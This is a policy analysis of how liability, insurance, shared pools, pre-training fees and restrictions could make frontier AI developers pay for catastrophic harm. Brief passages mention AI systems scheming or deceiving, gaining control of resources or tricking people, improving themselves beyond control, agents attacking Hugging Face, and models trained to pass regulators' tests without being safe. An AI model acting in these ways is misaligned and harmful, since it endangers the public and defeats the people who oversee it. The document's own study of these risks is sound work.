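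The law should make liability strict and clear. An insurer can reduce the claims it pays by helping its customers avoid lawsuits as well as by helping them avoid accidents. Strict liability leaves less to argue about, so preventing harm becomes the better investment. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered the whole industry would also have less reason to fund safety research. Research that finds a better precaution can raise the standard of care that courts expect, and customers who don't meet that standard would then owe more in damages.

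According to Trout's contacts in the industry, insurers also give disproportionate attention to large policies, those with limits above about $100 million. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on the results. Trout's ideal insurer is a mutual, which its customers own, because they then benefit directly from having fewer accidents.

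Competition between insurers can discourage them from funding safety research. If one insurer pays for research that makes a developer safer, another can offer that developer a lower premium without having paid for the research. A single insurer for all frontier developers would keep more of the benefit.

A badly designed law would miss most of these advantages. Trout describes a law that would require many companies to buy policies of about $100 million against all kinds of harm but let insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would then collect data on small accidents and do little about large ones. The biggest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. Trout's preferred law applies only to frontier developers, names the catastrophes that policies must cover, and bans captives. Weil would let a developer with enough spare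 capital insure itself. That would make money available to victims, but nobody outside the company and its investors would have to judge its risk.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. If the law required such policies anyway, developers couldn't legally train or release new models. To prevent this, Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten that if they don't, it will make insurance companies cover them jointly.

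Critics doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who base this doubt on the record of cyber insurance. Trout replies that insurers can still set premiums by a company's size and the industries it serves, and can require specific precautions even when they can't measure how well those precautions work. But a developer can lower a premium based on size only by doing less business, so the premium gives it no reason to do more safety research. Trout accepts that rough pricing may affect how much AI a company deploys without making the company much more careful.

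### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay all the damages from a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers pay the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. The others would normally pay only after the responsible developer had nothing left. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of an insurer that has failed.

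Suppose one of five developers, each worth $800 billion, causes $2 trillion of harm. It pays $800 billion, and the other four owe the rest, $300 billion each. If the chance of this happening is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected cost to each of the four is $30 million a year. A measure that halved the risk would be worth $15 million a year to each of them, or $60 million in total.

Friedman expects the threat of these bills to make developers monitor each other and agree on safety practices and outside audits. The threat would also give them a commercial reason to share alignment research. Today a developer that invents a better way to detect deception earns little by giving it to competitors, who can easily copy such tools once they are public. Under shared liability, every competitor that used the method would be less likely to trigger a bill for the inventor.

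The scheme has less effect on what a developer spends on the safety of its own systems. With or without the scheme, the most it can lose from its own accident is $800 billion. In the illustrative model, it would therefore still spend about $1.73 billion on its own safety, unless a lower risk reduced its share of its rivals' debts.

Whether safety research would reduce that share depends on how the law measured risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) mentions a formula that uses computing power and revenue from AI products, and Friedman adds the number of parameters in a company's models. These mostly measure size, so a company would lower its share by halving its computing power but not by doubling its alignment research. To reward safety research, the formula would need to include something like audit results.

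Even with a good formula, the scheme would penalise careful companies. If one of the four rivals were half as risky as each of the others, it would pay a seventh of the $1.2 trillion, or about $171 billion, for an accident it had nothing to do with. Friedman answers that the company would have owed more if it had been less careful. That gives it a reason to stay careful, but the bill could still ruin it.

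Friedman also considers whether developers would take more risks because their rivals share the cost. This is unlikely if the responsible company must use up its own money first. But if the government wanted to save a company that was close to an important safety discovery, its rivals could start paying earlier, perhaps through loans that the company had to repay. Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard would be partly useful, since it would give rivals more reason to watch each other.

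Developers that meet to agree on safety tests could also collude to keep prices high, or to set tests that a new competitor can't afford. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broader exemption would leave more room for agreements that have little to do with safety.

Shared liability could also give the whole industry a reason to oppose victims' claims. If a hospital sues one developer today and wins, that developer's rivals lose little. Under Friedman's scheme, the rivals might have to pay, so they might help fund the defence or keep quiet about damaging evidence. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

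The industry's combined wealth also limits how much developers can pay. Five companies worth $800 billion each could pay at most $4 trillion, and much less after a disaster, when investors would probably sell shares in all of them. The nuclear industry has a partial remedy. According to the credit-rating agency AM Best, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that insures American nuclear plants against damage to their own property, can bill its members for ten times their annual premium after a large loss. The mutual has never had to do this, but members need a good credit rating or must set aside collateral, so the money should be available.

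### The nuclear industry's pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a separate system for harm to the public from American nuclear plants, which combines insurance, shared payments and a cap on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes who pays after an accident.

| Part of the damages | Who pays | Most they pay |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
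| Next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, equally for each reactor | About $158 million per reactor |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | About $7.9 million per reactor |
| Everything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

*Payments for one accident at an American nuclear power plant.*

The law limits owners' payments into the pool to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so paying the full share of $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. The limit protects owners' finances but could delay compensation for victims. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, which makes claims easier to win.

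The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average insurance premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the $500 million limit. Insurers told Trout to expect 6 to 10% for AI. Insurers have decades of experience with nuclear power, and the largest set of claims so far, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost only about $71 million. No accident has used the shared pool.

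The pool gives an owner little reason to be safer than other owners. If a plant causes $10 billion of harm, its owner pays the same for each reactor as every other owner, however careless it was. That owner does lose the plant, and the insurer can raise its premiums after a bad inspection. In the 2024 paper, Trout similarly criticises the fees that plants paid for the government's protection, because the government based them on a plant's maximum power output and a safer plant of the same size paid no less.

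Critics of the cap call it a subsidy, because owners don't insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap would limit liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States to $47.8 billion. Supporters of the Act reply that it guarantees money to victims who might otherwise get less, or get it later.

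Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap, and victims could sue only the developer. In the hospital case described earlier, this would avoid the argument over how to divide blame among the developer, the cloud provider and others. Insurers could also commit more money to the developer, because they wouldn't have to reserve some for claims against other companies over the same accident.

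Trout defends the cap by pointing out that a company's assets limit its liability anyway. The strength of that argument depends on how high lawmakers set the cap. In the illustrative model, a developer that could owe $200 billion spends $1.15 billion on safety. With a cap of $16.3 billion, it would spend $0.49 billion. If it shared that $16.3 billion equally with four rivals, it would spend $0.38 billion, barely more than the $0.35 billion it would spend with no liability.

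The pool also depends on having many members. Five AI developers would have to pledge more than $3 billion each to match what the owners of 95 reactors promise. The largest developers could probably afford that, but the total would cover only 0.3% of the losses from a $5 trillion catastrophe.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he thinks regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe. If rules can't guarantee safety, he wants developers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes, to give them a reason to look for better methods. He thinks Price-Anderson makes sense only for those who see liability mainly as a way to compensate victims.

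Federal appeals courts still disagree about whether a nuclear company that followed federal safety rules can be liable, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in May 2026, so the answer depends on where the company is sued. An AI law modeled on nuclear liability law would need to specify whether following the rules protects a developer.

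### Paying before anything goes wrong

If the government charged developers in advance, it wouldn't have to wait for a near miss or hope that a company survived its own disaster. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes a fee for every training run above a certain size. In exchange, the government would promise to pay for catastrophes that developers can't insure against. Trout argues that governments end up paying for major disasters anyway, so they may as well collect something beforehand.

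In the simplified case, the fee would be $50 million, equal to the average cost of Weil's near-miss damages. The developer would pay it with certainty instead of having a 1% chance of owing $5 billion. The fee could also cover the risk of human extinction. At the hypothetical $5 million per death, the loss of eight billion people comes to $40,000 trillion, so a 1-in-a-million chance of it would cost the developer $40 billion.

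Weil prefers liability to a tax because the risk is hard to estimate in advance. Trout would survey experts, including developers, every year and use the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Experts give their own view and predict what the others will say, and they earn more when their view is more common than the group predicted. If 40% of experts say a training run is dangerous, but the average prediction was 20%, that 40% earn a bonus. The method works because people who hold a view usually take that as a sign that others hold it too, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

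Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their fees. Trout proposes making the bonuses large, filling most of the survey with independent experts, and ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Experts could also agree on their answers in advance, so Trout proposes fining those who collude and rewarding people who report them. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

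The fee would depend on the computing power used for training, adjusted for more efficient methods. It would have much the same weakness as the nuclear fees that Trout criticises. A developer can lower its fee by training a smaller model, but its safety research lowers the fee only if experts become less worried about models of that size in general. Its rivals would then pay less too, without having done the research.

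Trout proposes spending some of the revenue on safety research that developers choose. Under a method called quadratic financing, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and tops up the funding to the square of that sum. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The method favours research that helps many companies but that each would be reluctant to fund alone. One developer could fraudulently collect the $12 million by posing as four, so the scheme would need checks on who is really contributing.

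Catastrophe bonds collect money from investors before a disaster happens. In AI Frontiers, Weil and Daniel Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, describe how the bonds would work for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a high return each year. If a specified disaster happened, the entity would use the investors' money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

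Reti and Weil estimate that developers would pay 10 to 14% of their cover a year. Five developers paying $10 million each would have a total of $350 million to $500 million of cover. An independent index of each company's safety practices would raise or lower its rate. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $1 million a year for every percentage point that better safety took off its rate, which is too little to pay for much research. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by legal requirements, wider participation and growing confidence among investors.

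The bonds need a clear definition of a disaster. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might miss the real danger. One reader asked what would happen if the system tricked a person into helping it. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that a measurable event freezes the money and a court later confirms that the developer was liable.

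A regulator could also fine developers for creating a risk, as police fine drivers for speeding even when they hit nobody. The fine has to be large enough to make up for the cases the regulator misses. If a reckless release carries $50 million of expected harm and the regulator catches one in four such releases, the fine should be $200 million, which is 200 times the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation. To set fines, the regulator must estimate the risk, or lawmakers must decide in advance which conduct is too dangerous. Fines for listed conduct are close to ordinary safety rules and give developers little reason to look for precautions that aren't on the list.

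The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler charge that he calls "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that people lose control of it. If a system harmed someone in an accident that resembled the start of such an event, its developer would owe extra damages, which would multiply with each warning sign, such as self-improvement or deception. In a hypothetical case where each sign doubled the damages, a developer would owe $160 million for an accident with $10 million of harm and four warning signs. As under Weil's scheme, a developer would pay only after some harm, but the jury would count warning signs, which is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. However, nothing ensures that the resulting damages would be close to the size of the risk.

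### The five schemes side by side

| Scheme | When developers pay | Who pays | What someone has to know | Largest harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | After a smaller accident | The developer responsible | The chance and cost of a catastrophe that didn't happen | Any size, if near misses are common enough |
| Compulsory insurance | Every year, through premiums | The developer, then its insurer after an accident | The risk of each developer | The policy limit, such as $2 billion |
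| Shared residual liability | After a catastrophe | The developer responsible, then its rivals | How risky each developer is compared with the others | What the whole industry can pay |
| Nuclear model | Premiums every year, pool payments after an accident | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners | The insurer's risk estimate and the number of reactors | About $16.3 billion for one accident |
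| Fee before training | Before any harm | The developer | The chance and cost of a catastrophe | Any size, including extinction |

*The fee stands for the various forms of payment in advance. Near-miss damages and fees charge for a catastrophe, but they don't guarantee that its victims receive any money.*

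## Whether liability changes what firms spend on safety

Every scheme for charging AI developers assumes that companies take more care when accidents cost them more. No AI developer has yet had to pay for a catastrophe, so most of the evidence comes from companies that make medical devices, drill for oil or handle toxic chemicals, and a little comes from lawsuits over chatbots.

### Liability and research

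In theory, liability can either increase or reduce research. It rewards safer designs, but it also makes new products less profitable, especially when nobody knows their risks yet. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, knew of only two earlier statistical studies on which effect is stronger.

In a 1993 paper, the economists Viscusi and Moore compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research and development. Firms with higher liability costs did more research up to a moderate level of costs, but firms with very high costs did less. For the average firm, liability was associated with about 15% more research relative to the firm's size. However, firms that do a lot of research may make newer and riskier products, which cost more to insure. Viscusi and Moore also counted all research,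 so some of the extra work may have been unrelated to safety.

In the second study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell after some American states made it harder to sue doctors. A doctor who worries less about lawsuits has less reason to buy a device that prevents injuries, so manufacturers have less reason to invent one.

Galasso and Luo then studied a case in which liability did reduce innovation. Large chemical companies such as DuPont used to sell plastics to medical implant makers. When Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont because it still had money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed suppliers around the same time, and many stopped selling to implant makers altogether. Patents on other kinds of implant then fell by 36% compared with patents on other medical devices. They also fell compared with foreign firms'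 implant patents, which suggests that the loss of American suppliers mattered more than any fall in demand. DuPont's own research wasn't affected, since implants were a tiny part of its business.

In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo suggest that liability could affect suppliers in AI in a similar way. If a start-up's medical chatbot injured patients and the start-up went bankrupt, the patients might sue the frontier developer that supplied the model. The developer could respond by refusing to sell to medical start-ups, which would reduce its risk without any safety research. But a developer can also retrain its model to make it safer, whereas DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw implant.

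Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass lawsuits over particular products. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. During a lawsuit, the sued firm was about 40% less likely in any given year to seek approval for a new device of the same type. Competitors also slowed down, by about half as much. The slowdown didn't spread to other types of device, and it ended within about two years after the lawsuit did.

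During a lawsuit, however, firms became more likely to file safety-related patents in the affected technology, and these made up a larger share of their patents there. Galasso and Luo identified these patents by searching for words such as "safe" or "failure" in the title or summary. This method is rough but measures safety research more directly than any measure in the other studies. Devices launched during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reported deaths and injuries, though the researchers had no data on how many patients used each device.

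When the lawsuits ended, safety patenting fell back to its earlier level. The firms' extra research had addressed a harm that had already happened. An AI developer that behaved this way would start studying a danger only after people had sued over it, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell predicted that companies too poor to pay for the harm they might do would take too little care. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested a remedy that Texas adopted in 2001. The state required oil and gas producers to post a bond that pays for environmental damage if the producer can't. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003.

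| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry during the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Unplugged wells that departing producers left behind, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas), per drilling rig | Down 69% |

*What happened after Texas required bonds, according to Boomhower.*

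Other changes in the oil industry might have caused some of these effects, so Boomhower uses Louisiana, which had no such law, as a comparison in the study's *Online Appendix*. Blowouts still fell by 51%, and the effects on departures and unplugged wells barely changed.

The effect depended heavily on the producer's size. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers considered a producer's safety record when they set its premium, and the small producers with the worst records left the market. Their exit is part of the reason drilling in Texas became safer.

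A bond for AI developers could have a similar effect on a start-up with a dangerous model and very little money. It would have less effect on the largest companies, where the problem is the size of the possible harm.

Companies can also get rid of a liability by selling the asset that carries it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly license a risky model to a company with few assets, so a law requiring bonds would have to cover whoever ends up with the model.

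The US Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* allowed a test of the opposite change, a reduction in some companies' liability. Courts in parts of the country had made parent companies pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site if they controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the site itself.

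*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared factories in areas where a narrower rule on parent companies' liability had just taken effect with factories in areas where it already applied. The data covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, factories whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment didn't measurably change, so the extra pollution probably came from weaker prevention.

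The parent companies cut spending on equipment but not on cheaper measures such as better record-keeping. Safety research at an AI company is more like the equipment, because it is expensive and its benefits come slowly.

Both effects were concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts. They were also stronger when the parent was close to financial distress. Akey and Appel suggest that such parents cut prevention to free up money for more urgent needs. If AI developers behave the same way, weak liability would harm safety most when they are short of money.

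These are the clearest results on whether liability affects prevention, but they come from harms that are common and easy to measure. Inspectors can find toxic waste in the ground and often know whose it is, while a developer that skips research on scheming leaves no comparable evidence.

### What chatbot companies changed after lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death.

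| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Garcia sues. Within a day, the company announces stricter limits for minors and a reminder after an hour of use. |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Two Texas families sue. Within days, the company announces a separate model for teenagers. |
| May 2025 | Character.AI | A federal judge allows most of Garcia's claims to proceed. |
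| August 2025 | OpenAI | The Raines sue. OpenAI says the same day that it will introduce parental controls. |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI launches the parental controls. |
| October 2025 | Character.AI | The company says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18. |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Seven more lawsuits follow. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. |
| January 2026 | Character.AI | The company agrees to settle with Garcia and several other families. |

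*Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users and the companies' responses.*

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but it doesn't prove that they caused the changes, because some of the work had started earlier. Character.AI said in October 2024 that it had hired a head of trust and safety during the previous six months, and OpenAI had announced reminders to take breaks about three weeks before the Raines sued. New product features also take more than a day to design, so any feature announced within a day of a lawsuit was probably already in development.

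By autumn 2025, governments were also pressuring the companies. The Federal Trade Commission ordered both of them and several competitors to explain how they protected children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors one day after two senators introduced a bill to keep such chatbots away from children. The company attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators and didn't mention the lawsuits.

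Meta changed how its chatbots talk to teenagers in August 2025, after Reuters published internal rules that had allowed romantic conversations with children. The news story alone seems to have prompted the change. But lawsuits also attract news coverage, and a suit against one company alerts the others to their own legal risk. Because there are so few companies and they all watch the same cases, nobody can say how much would have changed if the families hadn't sued.

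Most of the known changes were safeguards against the harm alleged in the lawsuits, such as age checks, parental controls and referrals to crisis lines. Character.AI also said it would fund a non-profit safety laboratory for AI entertainment, and OpenAI offered up to $2 million, about 0.006% of its 2025 costs, in grants for research on AI and mental health. Neither company is known to have expanded its research on catastrophic risks in response to the lawsuits.

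One problem in the Raine case overlaps with alignment research. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable during long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may weaken. Finding out why this happens could help with other failures too. But firms already have a commercial reason, apart from liability, to research faults that customers can see.

Character.AI and the families also didn't disclose the terms of their settlements, so other developers can't use the amounts to estimate what a similar death would cost them.

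### Research that becomes evidence

Van der Merwe and his co-authors warned that the risk of creating evidence can discourage AI companies from studying dangers. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, predicts more generally that companies will avoid research that would put them at a disadvantage in court.

Meta offers a possible example. In court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, American school districts suing the company allege that it stopped an internal project in 2020 after finding that people felt less depressed and anxious when they gave up Facebook for a week. Meta says the study's methods were flawed. Whatever the reason for stopping, the school districts are now using the research in their case against the company.

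This can affect a developer's decision to test. Suppose the developer in the earlier hospital case is considering a test of how easily criminals could get around its safeguards. The first row below comes from the earlier calculation, and we invented all the probabilities.

| What the developer did before the attack | Chance that a court finds it careless | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran the test | 50% | $0.30 billion |
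| Ran the test, found a weakness and left it | 90% | $0.54 billion |
| Ran the test, found a weakness and fixed it as well as it could | 20% | $0.12 billion |

*How a test affects the damages a developer expects to pay after the hospital attack.*

If the developer considers only these damages, it should run the test only if it has at least a 57% chance of fixing what it finds. The real threshold is lower because a fix also makes the attack less likely. An ordinary software flaw is likely to be fixable, so the test is worth running. But nobody has a reliable fix for scheming, so the threat of a lawsuit discourages research most on the least understood dangers.

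Strict liability reduces this problem, because a memo that proves carelessness adds little to compensatory damages. It could still lead to punitive damages.

In the medical device industry, fear of creating evidence for lawsuits seems to have delayed new products without stopping safety research. A jury may take a new design as a sign that the old one was defective. Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, and people in the industry confirmed to them that this is a concern. Product launches also stayed low until a lawsuit ended, however long it took, which suggests that firms were waiting for it to finish. Yet the same firms filed more safety patents during those years, even though any lawyer can read a patent. Patents describe solutions, however, so this is weaker evidence about research on dangers that have none.

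### Rules that would protect the research

One possible remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from the legal consequences of testing. American law has partial versions. Medical device makers must report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and, according to Galasso and Luo, the law generally bars claimants from using these reports in civil lawsuits. A 2005 law lets hospitals analyse their own mistakes and share the analysis with a safety organisation without having to give it to a patient's lawyers, though the patient can still get the medical records.

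Lawyers can still read reports that are kept out of court. They search the FDA's public database for products that have injured many people and then advertise for clients. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA left 5.8 million reports out of that database under a little-known programme. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits were more common where there were more public reports, but that the number of hidden reports made no difference to how common lawsuits were.

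A safe harbour for AI would therefore need rules on who can see the results. Making the results public would leave developers some reason not to look for problems, but keeping them completely secret would prevent victims from learning what happened and other developers from fixing the same weakness. A compromise would be to protect the research if the developer promptly reports serious findings to a regulator and acts on them within a fixed time. As with the hospitals, the protection should cover the analysis but not the underlying records, such as logs of what a model did. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to label embarrassing records as safety research.

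Lawmakers could also have courts presume that a developer was careless if it skipped a test it could reasonably have run. In the table above, a developer that never ran the test might then have a 90% chance of being found careless, up from 50%. It would expect to pay $0.54 billion, as much as if it had found the weakness and ignored it, so it would gain nothing by skipping the test.

This works only for tests that already exist, so it suits routine evaluations. A safe harbour is probably better for open research questions, such as how to detect scheming, and a law could include both.

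### Are developers already motivated enough?

Some people in AI policy doubt that liability would change spending on safety much. They point out that after a catastrophe, a developer would lose customers, staff and political support even if it never paid damages. If an AI model did $1 billion of harm, the scandal could cost a company like Microsoft far more than the lawsuits.

In the illustrative model, added liability has little effect on safety spending when a company would already lose far more in business after an accident. If the company would lose $50 billion of business, another $1 billion in damages raises its yearly safety spending by only $10 million, or 3%.

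The objection is also partly right about the very largest disasters. If an accident did $5 trillion of harm and the company had been worth $800 billion, the company could pay damages only from what remained after customers and investors left.

| Business lost even without liability | Safety spending without liability | Safety spending with liability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.35 billion | $1.73 billion | $1.4 billion |
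| $400 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.73 billion | $0.35 billion |
| $720 billion | $1.68 billion | $1.73 billion | $0.05 billion |

*Results of the illustrative model for a company worth $800 billion, if liability takes everything that remains.*

If a disaster would destroy 90% of the company's value even without liability, ordinary liability adds almost nothing to the company's incentive to spend on safety. The company still spends less than it would if it had to pay for all of the harm. Closing that gap would take one of the schemes described earlier, such as damages for near misses or a fee before training.

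Liability makes the most difference in the first row, where the harm to outsiders is much larger than the loss of business. That is most likely when the victims aren't customers, or when the harm is spread thinly or hard to trace. Customers may tolerate such harm. OpenAI's revenue two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face suggests that most of its customers stayed. But that attack did limited harm, and a catastrophe might affect sales very differently.

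The objection also assumes that executives know how large the risk is. In the model, executives who put the starting risk at 0.5% instead of 2% would spend nothing on safety without liability, but $0.46 billion a year under the threat of $200 billion in damages. Executives who understand the danger may still not act on it alone. In Gan's model, developers race even though they would all lose their businesses in a catastrophe.

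Another reply is that a lawsuit could reveal why a system failed, even if damages would add little to what the company had already lost. After an accident, a company can keep its internal records private unless someone has the power to demand them, and a lawsuit gives the victims' lawyers that power. Once the cause was known, competitors could look for the same fault in their own models.

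## Charging for harm compared with restricting AI

A government that worries about catastrophic AI harm could restrict AI instead of charging for the damage. People who prefer charges can argue as follows:

1. General restrictions on AI lower developers' revenue.
2. Developers with less revenue cut their safety research.
3. A charge for harm makes safety research pay.
4. Governments should therefore charge for harm instead of restricting AI in general.

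In September 2026, the investor Joe Lonsdale made a looser version of this argument in American politics. He said that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause, and treated this as a reason not to regulate them. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agreed that the companies should be liable but said that this doesn't make regulation unnecessary, since aviation has and needs both.

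### Testing the premises

A limit on sales lowers revenue almost by definition, but a limit on training may not, because developers save money on training and can use the spare chips to serve customers. If the limit applies to every developer, none of them loses customers to a rival that kept training. In Gan's race model, developers are better off under a common rule that slows them all down than when they race.

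A short restriction may barely show in a company's accounts. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, and Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter.

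The claim that lower revenue hurts safety research has some support. Injuries rise modestly at companies short of cash, although nobody has shown that these companies cut safety first. At AI companies, however, the known safety cuts came while revenue was rising, usually under pressure from competition. A restriction that slowed all developers equally might protect safety research by relieving that pressure, even as it reduced their revenue. The pressure could get worse if the restriction applied to only some developers.

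Charges for harm also take money from developers, so liability can leave them short of funds too. But a developer can lower a well-designed charge by making its systems safer, whereas a general restriction costs it the same however careful it is.

The evidence that charging firms for harm increases prevention is fairly good for oil wells and toxic waste, where firms already know how to prevent the harm and inspectors can see the damage. For catastrophic AI harm, a charge can work this way only if the developer has to pay it, and under current law the developer would not have to pay most of it.

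Even if all three premises were true, and charges were therefore better than general restrictions, a law that requires a particular test or blocks a particular model could still be better than either.

### Halving deployment in the illustrative model

In the illustrative model, a general restriction could fail even when the developer has plenty of cash. Suppose a company would lose $50 billion of business after an accident but owe no damages. Its annual risk of an accident starts at 2%, and it spends $0.35 billion a year on safety, which lowers the risk to 1%.

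Suppose the government makes the company halve its deployment, meaning how much people use its systems, and this halves the starting risk to 1%. The company's best safety budget is now

s* = 0.5 × ln(0.01 × 50/0.5) = 0.5 × ln 1 = 0

in billions of dollars. Its first dollar of safety spending would prevent exactly a dollar of expected loss, so it has nothing to gain by spending it. The company closes its safety programme, and the annual risk stays at 1%. The public has given up half the use of the technology and is no safer.

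This result occurs because safety research no longer pays for itself, not because lower revenue leaves the company unable to afford it.

A milder restriction can raise the risk if the company's business shrinks along with its deployment. If both were cut by a quarter, the starting risk would be 1.5% and the business at stake would be worth $37.5 billion. The company would spend about $0.06 billion on safety, which would lower the risk to 1.33%.

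If the company is charged $200 billion for the accident and faces no restriction, it spends $1.15 billion on safety and the risk falls to 0.2%. A general restriction can also reduce the risk to 0.2%, but only by cutting deployment by 90%. Once the company has stopped spending on safety, that spending can't fall any further, so each additional cut in deployment lowers the risk directly.

The lost safety spending exactly cancels out the benefit of the restriction only because the model assumes that every halving of the risk costs the same. If doubling safety spending always halved the risk instead, halving deployment would reduce both safety spending and the remaining risk by 29%, as long as the business at stake stayed the same. A general restriction would then reduce risk, though by less than its supporters might expect.

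### Restrictions that do reduce the risk

A restriction works much better if it applies to the most dangerous systems. Suppose one model with unusual abilities in biology accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the company's 2% risk. If the government blocks that model, the starting risk falls to 0.4%. The company again spends nothing on safety, but the public is safer than before. A general restriction would have to cut deployment by 80% to reduce the risk as much.

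The government could also promise to lift the block once the company has adequate safeguards. Safety research would then bring in revenue. By the earlier rough calculation, a week's delay to a new model costs Anthropic about $260 million, so a $200 million research project that ended a block one week sooner would pay for itself. But the company earns this money by satisfying the regulator, and if the regulator's tests are poor, it may be cheaper to train the model to pass them than to make it safe.

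A general restriction also works if the company has other reasons to spend on safety, such as attracting recruits. If they kept the safety budget at $0.35 billion after deployment halved, the risk would fall to 0.5%. A law requiring the same spending would have the same effect if the money funded equally useful work. That is hard to guarantee for research on scheming, because nobody can specify it as precisely as a standard test.

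| Policy | Starting risk | Safety spending | Yearly risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $0.35 billion | 1% |
| Halve deployment | 1% | $0 | 1% |
| Halve deployment, with safety spending kept up | 1% | $0.35 billion | 0.5% |
| Block the most dangerous model | 0.4% | $0 | 0.4% |
| Charge $200 billion for an accident | 2% | $1.15 billion | 0.2% |
| Block the most dangerous model and charge $200 billion | 0.4% | $0.35 billion | 0.2% |

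*Results of the illustrative model, with $50 billion of business at stake in every row.*

In the last row, blocking the model adds no safety beyond what the charge provides, because the company responds by spending less. The block would matter a great deal if the company could avoid paying the $200 billion.

### Shavell's four criteria

Economists have long compared liability with regulation for other dangerous activities. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

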